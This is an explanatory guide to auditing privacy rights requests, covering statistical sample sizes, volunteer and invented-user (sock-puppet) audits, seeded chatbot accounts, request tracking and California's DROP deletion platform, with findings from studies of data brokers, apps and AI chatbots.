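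Sending requests on other people's behalf makes the test less covert, because a stranger's letter with a signed authorization does not look like an ordinary request. Asghari and colleagues did not mention the research in their letters, but some organizations visited the website of their email domain, which described the project. With an AI company, delegated requests are probably better for contesting a poor answer than for measuring how the company treats people who write for themselves.

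### Asking one AI company many times

In the broker studies, many companies each received one or a few requests, which gives a fair picture of an industry but little information about any one company. Only a handful of companies run the big chatbots, so an AI audit has to send each of them many requests.

A missing reply is always visible, so the detection probability *d* in the earlier formula is 1, and a company that fails a share *r* of requests passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so if all *n* requests get replies, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

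Thirty requests without a failure therefore still allow a true failure rate of about 10% (9.5% by exact calculation). A company that ignored one request in 20 would pass such a test 21% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 requests without a failure. One failure in 30 requests would raise the bound to about 15%. By the exact calculation, the three tests per broker in the Consumer Reports study could rule out only failure rates above 63%, and a single answered request rules out only rates above 95%.

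Large samples matter more if failures are rare, as they may well be at big consumer companies. *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025) compared how major online services handled access requests in 2018 and 2023. Nearly all of them had a satisfactory process, but the amount of data they supplied varied greatly. An audit of AI companies that only counted replies might find almost nothing wrong, so it should also check what the replies contain.

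For *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), Karnam, Dash and colleagues paid users in eight countries to request their data from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube and donate the parts relevant to the study. Among 49 people who had used TikTok for at least 450 days, some received about 180 days of viewing history and others about 455. The amount varied even among users in the same country, such as Germany or France. Instagram gave people either about one week of history or about two. A researcher with one account at each company would have seen only one of these versions and might have assumed that everyone received it.

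An auditor should spread requests across account characteristics the company can see, such as country, subscription plan, account age and whether memory is switched on. Thirty requests divided evenly among three plans leave only ten for each, and even if all ten succeed, the true failure rate for that plan could be as high as 26%. An auditor who wants to assess each plan separately needs a full sample for each.

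Recruiting more people is better than having each person send more requests, because a company may always treat the same account the same way. Some companies also limit repeat requests. Pöhn and colleagues found that Reddit and the German news site BILD.de accepted only one request per month, although most services allowed another immediately.

There are precedents for recruiting enough people. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited ChatGPT users through the survey platform Prolific, showed them how to request their data under the GDPR, and had them donate their conversations. About 300 people took part. Groups with a shared grievance can also organize their own requests. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes outsourced moderators in the AI industry who used GDPR requests to obtain their employment records. Companies sent them broken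 links, directed former employees to systems they could no longer log in to, and at first denied that the GDPR applied. An auditor who counted every reply as a success would have included some of these responses.

### Recognizable researchers and unusual volunteers

A company could treat a request differently if it recognizes the person asking. For *Let My Data Go*, van Kempen and colleagues avoided sending requests under their own names, because a web search would have revealed their research. The concern is realistic, because employees of some brokers had looked at an earlier researcher's LinkedIn profile, probably to verify the researcher's identity.

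A company will most likely take more care with a known privacy researcher. If so, the true failure rate among data brokers would be higher than 43%, and the failures the team found would still count. An audit that found no failures would be much weaker evidence, because the company might have behaved well only for the researcher. Using volunteers with no public connection to privacy research largely solves this problem, but ethics boards can object. Van Kempen and colleagues believed their ethics board would almost certainly refuse to let them recruit people to file requests under their real names.

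An AI company may also recognize an audit if 30 people send it the same letter in the same week, whereas 454 brokers that receive one letter each have no other letters to compare it with. Auditors can spread the requests over several months and let volunteers rephrase them, though this makes the answers harder to compare. Volunteers should also avoid discussing the audit with the chatbot they are testing, since the company stores those conversations.

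Volunteers also differ from typical users. Consumer Reports recruited its testers through its own members, partner organizations and social media, ran the test only in English, and expected the testers to know more about privacy than other Californians. It suspected that ordinary people would give up sooner, so its results probably understate how hard the process is. *Bowling with ChatGPT* accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes newer and lighter users.

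A sample of enthusiastic volunteers can't show what share of all users would manage to find a request form. It is much better at showing whether a company answers a properly filed request, because the company usually can't tell how well informed the sender is. Random assignment, as in the Consumer Reports study, helps to compare companies fairly, but it doesn't make the volunteers typical of all users.

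Dropouts can distort the results more than the choice of recruits. A participant required to send a passport scan may stop reporting to the auditor, and leaving that person out of the results would make the company look better. The auditor should follow up with everyone who started a request and publish how many never finished.

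## Sock-puppet audits: requests from invented users

In a sock-puppet audit, the auditor invents a user and controls their name, their data and everything they do. This gives the auditor ground truth, or independent knowledge to check the company's answer against. A real volunteer rarely knows everything a company holds about them, because they forget what they typed and the company may have scraped or bought data they have never seen.

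Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues proposed sock-puppet audits in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014) as one of five ways to test whether an online platform discriminates. Auditors can read the platform's code, survey its users, scrape its pages with automated queries, run programs that impersonate users (sock puppets), or recruit a crowd of real people as testers. The idea came from studies of hiring discrimination, in which researchers send employers equivalent résumés from fictitious applicants and vary only the name. A person can also operate a sock puppet by hand, as Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues explain in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (2025). This broader definition is more useful for rights requests, because the user being invented matters far more than whether a person or a program submits the request.

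Sandvig and colleagues also pointed out that auditors can use puppets to explore subjects that real participants may not want to discuss, such as poverty or being HIV-positive. An auditor can likewise tell a chatbot about an epilepsy diagnosis without revealing a real patient's condition.

An invented user can be a stranger to the company or a customer. The company should answer any request from a stranger by saying it holds nothing about them. An invented customer has a seeded account, in which the auditor has planted known data by using the service, so the company should hold at least that data. Requests from strangers can reveal that a company claims to have deleted data it never had, but only seeded accounts can reveal that it leaves data out of a copy or fails to delete it.

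### Requests from two people who did not exist

For *Let My Data Go*, van Kempen and colleagues invented two people and sent requests in their names to California's registered data brokers between October and December 2025. Patrick Puzzolente, 32, of a trailer park in Riverside, asked for his data to be deleted, and Annamaria Krahenschrei, 65, of Sacramento, asked to opt out of the sale of hers. The team searched for both names to make sure no real person had them, and gave each identity a working email address, a fake phone number and a fake advertising ID, the code advertisers use to recognize a phone.

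The register listed 535 brokers. The team managed to send 322 deletion requests and 358 opt-out requests. It most often left a broker out because the broker demanded information the team could not or would not invent, such as a Social Security number. That ruled out 85 brokers for deletion and 82 for opt-outs.

Only 97 of the 322 deletion requests produced a result, although California requires a business to tell people whether it has complied. Some brokers probably treat the page shown after someone submits a form as their answer. That is reasonable if the page says the broker has deleted the data, but not if it only acknowledges the form. The 70% of requests without a result therefore measures how often people are left not knowing, and the share of brokers that did nothing could be much lower.

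When they received opt-out requests, 22% of brokers tried to verify the sender's identity, which California forbids for this type of request. Another 39% asked for more personal information than they seemed to need to find her in their records. The team counted this only as potential noncompliance.

Three brokers began sending marketing emails to the invented users, although businesses may use the details in a request only to handle it. Each identity used one address for hundreds of brokers, so the team could not have told which broker was responsible if one had passed it on to another company. Using a separate address for each broker would solve this.

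The study is less suited to comparing deletion requests with opt-outs. Puzzolente sent every deletion request and Krahenschrei every opt-out. The wording also differed between the two sets, and a different researcher handled each. Any difference in the brokers' behavior could come from the type of request, the person or the wording.

### What a false confirmation proves

Brokers gave a wrong answer to about 2.5% of the deletion requests, or roughly eight, usually saying that they had deleted the person's data. These answers came from about one in twelve of the brokers that gave any result.

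When a broker confirms that it deleted an invented user's data, its confirmation clearly doesn't depend on finding a record, so real people can't learn anything about their own data from it either. But the broker may still delete real people's data properly and send the same text whether it matched one record or none. Or it may have deleted the details that the team supplied in the request. The Riverside trailer park is a real place, so a broker that matched loosely on the address could conceivably have deleted a resident's record. Van Kempen and colleagues class these answers as potential noncompliance, which seems right.

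Requests from invented people with no data on file can't reveal whether a broker fails to find data it holds on real people. A broker that never searches its database could tell everyone that it found no data, and that answer would be correct for each of these invented people.

For a similar reason, the team could not test whether the requests took effect. The brokers had no data on either person to delete or sell. The team proposes that people whose data the brokers do hold could ask for deletion and later file access requests to see whether the data is gone, but considers recruiting them ethically difficult. Van Kempen and colleagues add that some brokers may have ignored the requests because they looked fake, in which case the 70% would overstate how often real people go without a result.

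The difficulty is partly specific to data brokers. Planting data with an app or a chatbot is much easier, since anyone can sign up and use it.

### Invented users who used the apps first

Samarin and colleagues used invented users to audit 109 Android apps. They gave each test phone its own invented user and spent 15 to 20 minutes in each app, creating an account wherever they could (91 apps). The phones ran a modified version of Android that recorded everything the apps sent, including encrypted traffic. The team then used the invented user's email address to ask the developers for a copy of the data, and compared each reply with the recording.

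The testers used invented details because with their own names they could not have known whether a company had obtained a piece of data during the test or years earlier. They also argued that the requests were legally valid, because they lived in California and the CCPA protects residents "however identified", which covers people who use a pseudonym.

Only nine developers disclosed everything the team had seen their apps collect. Of the 69 that supplied data, 55 left out identifiers such as the advertising ID and 21 left out location data. Eight developers replied that they held no data on the user, but the recordings showed that seven of their apps had collected some, including one that had sent precise GPS coordinates.

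The team saw 75 apps collect identifiers. Only 22 of the replies disclosed this, but 74 of the privacy policies did, so the developers do not seem to have been hiding it. Samarin and colleagues suspect that many developers answer requests with tools that pull records from their customer databases. Such tools could easily miss data that advertising and analytics code in an app sends elsewhere.

The recordings give a minimum for what the apps collected, since the team may not have recognized some data. But they show only that data left the phone, so a developer that said it held nothing may have been right about its own servers. A stricter test would use data the company must store to provide its service, such as a chatbot's conversation history.

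### Seeding a chatbot account

In *FORGETMENOT*, the closest existing model for such an audit, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested the memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, from job title to medical history. The values were rare but plausible, such as a young adult with an unusual chronic illness, so that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess them. They spread the attributes over about 13 conversations per person, each 10 to 14 turns long and built around an ordinary task such as drafting an email. Some messages contained typos and unfinished sentences, as real ones do. They opened the accounts with details that differed from the invented person's, so a chatbot that knew the person's name must have learned it from a conversation.

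An auditor who plans to make rights requests should also log every message and reply, with the time, account, subscription plan and settings in force. The log should include any files the auditor uploaded and any feedback they gave, since feedback can override a training opt-out. Connectors, which link a chatbot to services such as email, are best left off. Mireshghallah and Li note that connectors import user data automatically and scatter it, so the account would contain data missing from the log.

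The auditor's log can also list actions that never reached the company. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) ran bots that watched videos, liked them and followed accounts, then used GDPR requests to get TikTok's data on the bots. The data suggested that TikTok's recommendation system had ignored some of the likes and follows. The follow button on the website did not seem to work even for ordinary accounts. Someone auditing a chatbot can guard against this by reopening the chat history after each session and saving a copy of what the company displays.

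Scripts should avoid anything that safety systems are likely to flag, unless the audit tests how the company handles flagged chats. Jarin and colleagues gave their invented users histories of drug use and self-harm, which made sense for a study of sensitive memories. In a deletion audit, the same material could get chats flagged, and the company could then lawfully keep what the auditor expected it to erase.

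Before requesting deletion, the auditor needs to check that the chatbot can recall the planted facts (a positive control), because a fact that never entered the chatbot's memory can't be used to test deletion. Jarin and colleagues found that after ordinary conversations, with the chat history deleted, ChatGPT's memory held 81% of the planted attributes and Claude's held only 31%. The page where a chatbot lists its memories isn't a good check by itself, because questions about individual attributes revealed on average about 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the page did.

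The team then deleted all chats and memories through the controls that users have, except on Gemini, where the option to delete memories was unavailable and they deleted only the chat activity. When they asked again 48 hours later, all five chatbots still disclosed some of the planted data. Averaged over the ways of seeding and questioning, ChatGPT did so in 17.8% of responses, Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%.

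These figures are probably somewhat too high. The design did not include an account that had never received the data, so some of the disclosures could be lucky guesses, especially for attributes with only a few possible values, such as relationship status. But ChatGPT still mentioned the approval of a work visa and a history of ulcerative colitis, which it could hardly have guessed. The results are good evidence that ChatGPT kept using some of what users had told it after they used the delete buttons, but not that OpenAI missed its own 30-day deadline for erasing chats.

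A chatbot's refusal to answer doesn't show that the data has been deleted. In *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025) planted a fake name, age and card number in ChatGPT and Replika accounts, then asked about them as if the user had died. ChatGPT refused to disclose personal data, while Replika revealed sensitive and financial details. Auditors should count refusals separately from "I don't know" answers.

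Questions can also plant data, so a question about a planted fact should never contain the answer. An auditor who asks "Is my sister still called Odalys?" has told the chatbot the sister's name again, and the chatbot may store it.

### Accounts that differ in one setting

One seeded account can show that something happened, but usually not why. To learn what a setting or request does, an auditor needs at least two accounts that differ only in that setting or request. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) explains the reasoning for social media, where AI models can operate the puppets. A model may behave unlike a real user, but if it behaves the same way in both accounts, the effects of its unusual behavior largely cancel out when the auditor compares the accounts.

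Two accounts that receive the same treatment can still differ by chance, because chatbots vary their answers. Mosnar and colleagues measured this kind of noise on TikTok by running pairs of bots that behaved identically. In *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), an audit of AI browser assistants, the researchers put their test questions to an assistant without first giving it any information about the user. A chatbot audit can combine these controls:

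| Account | What the auditor does | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Plants data and changes nothing | Whether the test can find the data at all |
| Treated | Plants data, then opts out or asks for deletion | The effect of the request, compared with the untouched account |
| Duplicate | Treats it exactly like the untouched account | How much two accounts differ by chance |
| Blank | Plants nothing, then asks the same questions | How often the chatbot guesses correctly |

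The auditor should write a pool of similar, equally unusual facts and randomly assign a different one to each account. If two accounts both mention a parrot called Brisket and a later model mentions the parrot, the auditor can't tell which account the detail came from. The auditor should also choose at random which account in each pair gets the treatment, such as an opt-out request. Otherwise they might always opt out on the account they opened first, and the account's age could explain the result.

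Suppose an auditor runs 20 such pairs, deletes the planted fact from one account in each and questions both a month later. If deletion had no effect, then in any pair where only one account recalled its fact, that account would be equally likely to be either one. If there were six such pairs and the untouched account was the one that remembered every time, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The auditor could be fairly confident that deletion has some effect. To find out whether it removes everything, they would have to compare the treated accounts with the blank ones.

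### Keeping the accounts apart

The comparison becomes unreliable if the company realizes that the two accounts belong to one person. It might then apply an opt-out to both, or let what it learned from one account affect the other. The accounts would look more alike than they should, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the setting does nothing.

Companies can link accounts that share a device, browser cookies, a phone number, a payment card or a network address. Each account therefore needs its own email address and its own device, or at least its own browser profile. It also needs its own phone number if the service asks for one, and its own payment card if it is on a paid plan. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers gave each puppet an email account and matched its language and time zone to a residential network address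 in the United States. They also checked that the browser did not reveal their true location.

Auditors of rights requests have good reason not to disguise a puppet's address. A person's rights depend on where they live, so a company could object that the puppet was never entitled to an answer. It is safer to use testers who live where the law being tested applies, as Samarin and colleagues did.

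Planted facts can also reach the company by another route. If someone auditing Gemini keeps the scripts in Google Docs, Google holds a second copy that the puppet's deletion requests won't cover. Jarin and colleagues used an OpenAI model to write the conversations that they later typed into ChatGPT. This should matter little in a test of memory, which is tied to an account, but in a test of training it would give the text a second way into the training data. Scripts are best written and stored offline, and the auditor should not publish any planted fact until the audit is over.

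### Fake accounts that companies notice

Researchers often hide that their accounts are fake to see how a platform treats ordinary users, according to *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025). Platforms try to detect such accounts, and TikTok banned some of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during their audit and others after it. A ban during a deletion test would ruin the test, because the company might delete or keep the data for reasons unrelated to the request.

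Jarin and colleagues dropped Grok because its bot detection made automated use unreliable, and they left out Mistral's chatbot because its free plan allowed only about 25 messages a day. For the other chatbots, a person logged in to each account, solved the CAPTCHAs and entered the security codes before software took over. The study therefore covers only companies whose defenses allowed this method.

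Sock puppets for a rights audit are probably better run by hand than automated. An account needs perhaps a hundred messages, which a person can type in a few evenings. Panigutti and colleagues note that manual puppets take a lot of work but adapt more easily to unexpected events. The auditor also needs far fewer test questions than Jarin and colleagues asked. Their accounts received about 18 turns of questioning for every turn that planted data, which no ordinary user would do.

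A company that notices a fake account but says nothing is harder to deal with. If it excludes suspected bots from its training data, for example, the planted text would never turn up in a model and the opt-out would appear to work. Auditors can guard against this mistake by also planting text in fake accounts that don't opt out, because that text would be missing too.

### Identity checks that an invented person cannot pass

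Companies are supposed to verify a requester's identity before they hand over or delete data, but invented users have no identity documents. A few developers asked Samarin and colleagues for a recent phone bill, a copy of a government ID or a phone call. Five wanted a declaration under penalty of perjury, which an invented person can't lawfully give. The testers asked to verify by logging in to their accounts instead, and two companies agreed. Five requests failed because the testers could not satisfy the company's identity checks.

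When a company demands proof of identity that an invented user can't provide, the auditor should count the case separately, as with volunteers who refuse to send a passport scan. Leaving these companies out distorts the results. Van Kempen and colleagues could send deletion requests to only 322 brokers, whereas the earlier access study, in which a real person made the requests, covered 454. Their figures apply to brokers with fairly light identity checks and are a poor guide to the 85 that demanded more.

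Seeded accounts mostly avoid the problem of proving an invented user's identity, because California allows a business to verify account holders through their existing login. In Samarin and colleagues' study, 35 of the 109 developers asked the testers to log in, which an invented user can do.

If an AI company requires a government ID, the auditor can have a real volunteer open a new account under their own name and type in the scripted facts. The volunteer can pass the identity check, and the auditor still knows what was entered into the account. The auditor won't know what else the company has collected about the volunteer, so they can check whether the reply includes the scripted facts but not whether it is complete.

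## Request tracking: following each request over time

Request tracking means recording every request and everything that happens to it, then comparing the dates with the deadlines. It works whether the requests come from volunteers or invented users. Tracking may need to continue for months because replies can arrive late. When van Kempen and colleagues sent requests from two invented people, the last answers came about 60 days after the deletion requests and about 100 days after the opt-outs. An auditor who stopped after 45 days would have recorded the brokers that answered later as unresponsive.

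### What to record

| Event | What the auditor writes down |
|---|---|
| Request sent | Date, channel, exact wording, and the account's plan and settings |
| Acknowledgment | Date, with a saved copy of the page or email |
| Identity demand | What the company asked for and when, and whether the law allows it to ask |
| Pause | The days the company spent waiting for the requester |
| Reply | Date and full contents |
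| Completeness | Complete, incomplete, empty or refused, judged against what the requester knows |
| Follow-up | Every reminder, and what changed after it |
| Complaint | Date, the authority that received it, and the result |
| Final outcome | The state of the request on the day the auditor closes the record |

Replies can be hard to match to requests. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) examined how 250 of California's registered data brokers take requests. Some brokers showed a confirmation page, some sent an email, some did neither, and some wrote under another company's name. One researcher got an email from an unknown company asking them to verify their name, with no hint of which request it concerned. Using a separate email address for each company also helps match replies to requests. Phone contact is harder to track because callbacks are easy to miss,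 as van Kempen and colleagues noted in their earlier access study.

### Rules that change the result

Suppose a Californian asks a chatbot company for a copy of her data on March 2. The company asks for proof of identity on March 20, she sends it on April 9, and the copy arrives on April 28. The request took 57 days, 20 of which the company spent waiting for her. In their access study, van Kempen and colleagues did not penalize brokers for the researcher's delays. By that rule, the company took 37 days and met California's 45-day deadline. But the legal deadline includes time spent on identity checks, so the reply was 12 days late unless the company had announced an extension. An auditor who has all four dates can report both results.

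Web forms raise a similar problem, since many end with a page that thanks the user for the request. In the study with invented people, 97 of 322 deletion requests (30%) produced a result. If an auditor had also counted, say, 100 thank-you pages as answers, the share would have risen to 61%, though nobody would have learned anything more about their data. The auditor should classify each page by its wording and save it so that a second person can classify it independently.

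What counts as an answer matters just as much for access requests. *Study on Subject Data Access in Online Advertising After the GDPR* covers 38 companies that had tracked the researchers online. Of these, 21 (55%) disclosed information in time, but only 13 (34%) sent a copy of the data.

Some requests will still be open when the auditor last hears about them. Suppose 100 volunteers each send a request, and 40 have an answer by day 10. On day 11, 20 of the others stop reporting, and by day 30, 20 of the remaining 40 have an answer. Counting the dropouts as unanswered gives a 40% failure rate, and leaving them out gives 25%. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a trial, and many use the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It multiplies the shares still waiting at each step, counting only people still under observation. Here that is 60/100 × 20/40, or 30%. The estimate assumes that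 the dropouts would have received answers at the same rate as the volunteers who kept reporting, which is doubtful if they left because the company demanded a passport.

### noyb's 121 requests

noyb, an Austrian privacy group that brings cases under the GDPR, including a complaint against OpenAI, has kept records of access requests for years. noyb's *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) analyzes 121 requests made since 2018. Only 16.5% received a satisfactory reply, 53.7% received an incomplete one, and almost 30% received none. In whole numbers, that is 20, 65 and 36 requests.

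These figures are a poor estimate of how often companies in general fail, because all 121 requests relate to noyb's own cases. Someone who promptly receives a full copy has little reason to go to noyb, so the sample probably includes few successful requests. noyb included at most two requests per company, which stops one company from dominating the total but does not make the companies typical. It also does not explain what it counted as satisfactory. It published the analysis to oppose a European Commission proposal to limit access requests to "data protection purposes", so it had a reason to stress companies' failures.

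noyb suspects that people without lawyers, or without the time to send reminders, would do even worse. That may well be true at the same companies, even if the average company does better than those in the sample. The records are most useful for showing what happens after a first bad reply. noyb reports that TikTok, AliExpress and WeChat still had not fully answered after several follow-ups, which an audit that recorded only the first reply would have missed.

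### Asking the same companies again

Repeated requests can show whether companies improve. *How do app vendors respond to subject access requests?* (2020), by Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann, followed 225 phone apps over four years. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Computer Scientists on Undercover Mission* (2020), the researchers used fake profiles and asked the vendors for their data in 2015, 2018 and 2019. They counted a reply as acceptable if it contained the data or credibly explained that the vendor no longer held any. The share of acceptable replies fell from 53% in 2018 to 41% in 2019, even though the GDPR had taken effect in May 2018.

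On average, about 20% of vendors never responded, so counting any reply as a success would have given a success rate near 80%. Between 7% and 13% of replies contained deceptive or misleading statements, and one vendor sent sensitive data about someone else.

Over the four years, 27% of the user accounts disappeared, mostly without proper notice of what would happen to the data, and vendors discontinued 9% of the apps. A company that closes dormant accounts can later truthfully reply that it holds no data. Anyone tracking a chatbot account over several years should therefore log in occasionally and record each login.

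A later copy can also show that an earlier one was incomplete. In *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, Pöhn and Gruschka compared copies from November 2018 and November 2023 for two people's long-standing accounts at Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp. Amazon's 2023 copy contained 44 new files with old content, such as digital orders from 2012 and viewing history from 2014. Apple's contained new folders with data from as early as 2011. Pöhn and Gruschka concluded that neither company had supplied everything in 2018 and suspected the same of Facebook.

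This is strong evidence, since Amazon could hardly have acquired its own customers' 2014 viewing history after 2018. But the 2023 copies could be incomplete too. Pöhn and Gruschka say they cannot prove that any copy is complete, though they were sure Microsoft's was incomplete because it lacked basic registration data.

The 2023 copies also contained data the users thought was gone. Amazon still listed old email addresses, and Facebook listed a blog page that the user had deleted. Both users relied on memory rather than a log, and removing an address from a profile is not a formal deletion request. These findings could guide a controlled test, but they don't prove that the companies ignored a request.

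### Request counts that companies publish

California requires businesses that handle the personal data of at least 10 million Californians to do part of the tracking themselves. By July 1 each year, they must publish how many rights requests they fulfilled in the previous calendar year and how long they typically took to respond. Data brokers must publish such counts regardless of size.

Gueorguieva and colleagues read the privacy policies of all 522 brokers registered in 2025, before the July deadline and again 45 days after it. After the deadline, only 9% reported everything the law requires, and 45% reported nothing. The brokers that did report said they had fulfilled over 80% of most types of request, and 73% of requests to know. These rates aren't directly comparable with the much lower 57% answer rate that one real person got from brokers in 2024–2025, because the two figures measure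 different things. The published rates also come only from brokers that chose to publish them, and no outsider can check them against the requests.

Some published counts are unreliable. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that 7% of brokers gave totals that did not equal the requests granted plus the requests denied, and 44% gave figures for the wrong year or for a year the researchers could not verify. Brokers also report counts to the state registry, and these should match the ones on their websites. Of the 457 brokers the researchers could compare, only 27 had identical figures in both places, and 77 had given the registry lower figures.

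In 2025 the state replaced missing entries in the registry with zeros, so a broker that received no requests now looks the same as one that did not report. An auditor's own spreadsheet should record these two cases differently.

Brokers have more reason to be careful with the registry than with their websites. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that false entries, even honest mistakes, bring a fine of $200 a day, and that the agency has already seen incorrect entries. According to Gueorguieva and colleagues, brokers face no fine for failing to post their counts online.

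A published count is most convincing when it makes the company look bad, because companies have little reason to invent such a figure. According to noyb, Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, reported that it had answered 0% of access and deletion requests in 2022.

The duty to publish probably covers the largest AI companies too, since 10 million people is only about a quarter of California's population. An auditor can look for the counts each July in a company's privacy policy or on a page linked from it, but needs to know what they include. Google's total, for example, could combine Gemini with Search and YouTube. The required categories include deletion and opt-outs from sale but not training opt-outs, so a company could publish everything the law requires without revealing how many people opted out of training. The counts could also depend on whether clicking "delete chat"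 is a deletion request. If it is, a chatbot company might report millions of fulfilled requests that involved no form or reply.

For comparison, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked at 20 popular websites not owned by data brokers. The sites reported a median of 20,733 requests a year, but many left out some types of request, and some reported fewer than 1,000 in total. An AI company's counts would be more useful if they separated formal requests from clicks, the chatbot from other products, and Californians from everyone else.

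### California's deletion platform

Since January 2026, Californians have been able to ask every registered data broker to delete their data with a single request, through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). Brokers had to start processing these requests on August 1, and must do so again every 45 days. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains the process. The platform turns details such as an email address into a scrambled code, or hash. Each broker scrambles its own records the same way and looks for matches. It then reports one of four results:

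- "Record deleted" means that the broker found a match and deleted whatever the law did not let it keep.
- "Record exempted" means that it found a match but may lawfully keep the data.
- "Record opted out of sale" means that the details matched several people, so the broker may keep the data but not sell or share it.
- "Record not found" means that the broker either has no data on the person or could not match it.

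A "not found" result is the hardest to interpret, because someone who gives DROP a new email address may get it from a broker that has a detailed file under their old one.

Clym, a company that sells privacy-compliance tools, reports that only about 30% of brokers were processing requests in the first week of August. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because brokers work on a 45-day cycle.

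By early October, over 550,000 people had signed up, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). At least one broker had deleted data for 99% of these people, and 100 or more brokers had done so for 70%. In late November, the agency reported over 600,000 users and an average of more than 200 deletions each. Tobin's *The Fine Print* (2026) examines these figures. Brokers enter the results themselves, so the figures show what brokers say they did. A broker can also accurately report "Record deleted" while copies remain in backups, as California law allows. Tobin suggests that the agency publish a separate count for each of the four results, and that auditors compare a sample of reported deletions with the data brokers actually hold. Independent audits of brokers become mandatory in 2028.

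DROP is still a big improvement for tracking because it requires every broker to report a result. When van Kempen and colleagues wrote to brokers one at a time, most deletion requests never produced one. But outsiders can't easily test DROP with invented people, because users must first prove to the state that they live in California.

### Access, deletion, then access again

Real people can check a reported deletion by asking for a copy of their data before and after it. Herrmann and Lindemann carried out the first two steps, access and deletion, in their 2016 study. Four weeks after their last exchange about access, they began the deletion step by trying to delete each account themselves in the app or on the vendor's website. CalMatters (2026), a Californian news organization, is organizing the full sequence with The Markup. Their readers file a DROP request, then ask some of the country's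 largest data brokers for their data, and ask again after the August deadline. This order can work because brokers did not have to process DROP requests until August, but the first copy has to arrive before the broker processes the deletion, or there is nothing to compare the second one with.

| First copy | Second copy | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the item | Does not contain it | The item is gone from the records the company searches for access requests |
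| Contains the item | Contains it | The company did not delete it, had a lawful reason to keep it, or collected it again |
| Does not contain it | Does not contain it | Nothing |
| Does not contain it | Contains it | The first copy was incomplete, or the company collected the item later |

A clean second copy, as in the first row, is good evidence about only one set of records. If the company uses the same customer database to answer access requests and carry out deletions, the item could remain in server logs or a training corpus without appearing in either copy. The company may also have disconnected the item from the person's name instead of erasing it.

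The item could also have disappeared for another reason, such as routine expiry. To check, the auditor can make two access requests from a matching account that never asks for deletion. If the item disappears from both accounts, the deletion request probably wasn't the cause.

After a deletion request, a data broker's response to a second access request may still contain some data, because California requires brokers to retain the minimum they need to keep honoring the deletion. The second access request also gives the broker a name and an email address again.

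With a chatbot, deleting individual conversations is better than deleting the whole account, because a user who closes her account may lose the login that proves who she is. The second access request should wait until the company's own erasure period has passed, which is 30 days for ChatGPT. A third request several months later would show whether the data has come back, for example from a backup. In California it may have to wait longer, because a business need only answer two requests to know from the same person in any 12 months.

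## Testing chatbot data-access requests

Chatbot users can check a reply to an access request better than most people can, because much of what the company holds about them is text they typed themselves. An auditor can enter known text into a test account, request the account's data, and calculate what share of the text comes back. The other data the company holds is harder to check because it includes notes and scores that its software creates without notifying the user.

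### What a complete reply would contain

Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, entitles people to confirmation that a company is processing their data, a copy of the data, and an explanation of what the company does with it. Maciej Gawronski, a lawyer in Warsaw, quotes the required explanations in full in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (2023), a case against OpenAI on behalf of the privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik. The company must state its purposes, the categories of data, the recipients, the storage period, and the source of any data it did not get from the person. It must also explain any significant automated decisions it makes about the person and list the person's other rights, such as the right to complain to a regulator.

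For a chatbot, this comes to roughly ten kinds of information. The last column of the table shows which of these ChatGPT's automatic export included between July 2025 and January 2026, judging by the files that *Bowling with ChatGPT* describes.

| Information | What a complete reply would include | In ChatGPT's export |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | Name, contact details, plan and settings | Yes, at least name and contact details |
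| Conversations | Both sides of every chat, with dates | Yes |
| Files | Uploads, and anything the chatbot made for the user | Yes |
| Feedback | Every rating the user gave | Yes |
| Memory entries | Every note the chatbot can use in later chats | Traces in the conversation file |
| Inferred traits | Anything the company has worked out about the user, such as age or interests | Not among the files described |
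| Safety scores | Misuse flags and scores linked to the user's chats | Not among the files described |
| Recipients | The names of the companies that received the data | Not among the files described |
| Sources | Where the company got data that the user did not supply | Not among the files described |
| Training use | Whether the company has used the data to train models | Not among the files described |

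An export is a product feature that copies records out of a user's account on request. A good export can fulfill most of the duty to supply a copy, but it mainly returns things the user could already see. The lower half of the table lists records the company made for itself and questions that a person at the company probably has to answer, so a company that replies to a letter by pointing to the export has answered only part of the letter. Few of the products that Kochar and colleagues reviewed documented an export, so users of many products have to write to the company anyway.

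The EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2023 that a company answering an access request must tell people specifically who received their data. It can name categories instead, such as "service providers", only if it cannot identify the recipients or can show that the request is plainly unfounded or excessive.

### What donated exports contained

Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* received $5 for their conversations and smaller sums for optional files, such as uploads and feedback. The 300 participants donated 138,231 conversations with 825,672 exchanges, dated from December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, to January 2026. They averaged 461 conversations over 714 days, so ChatGPT's export can reach back years.

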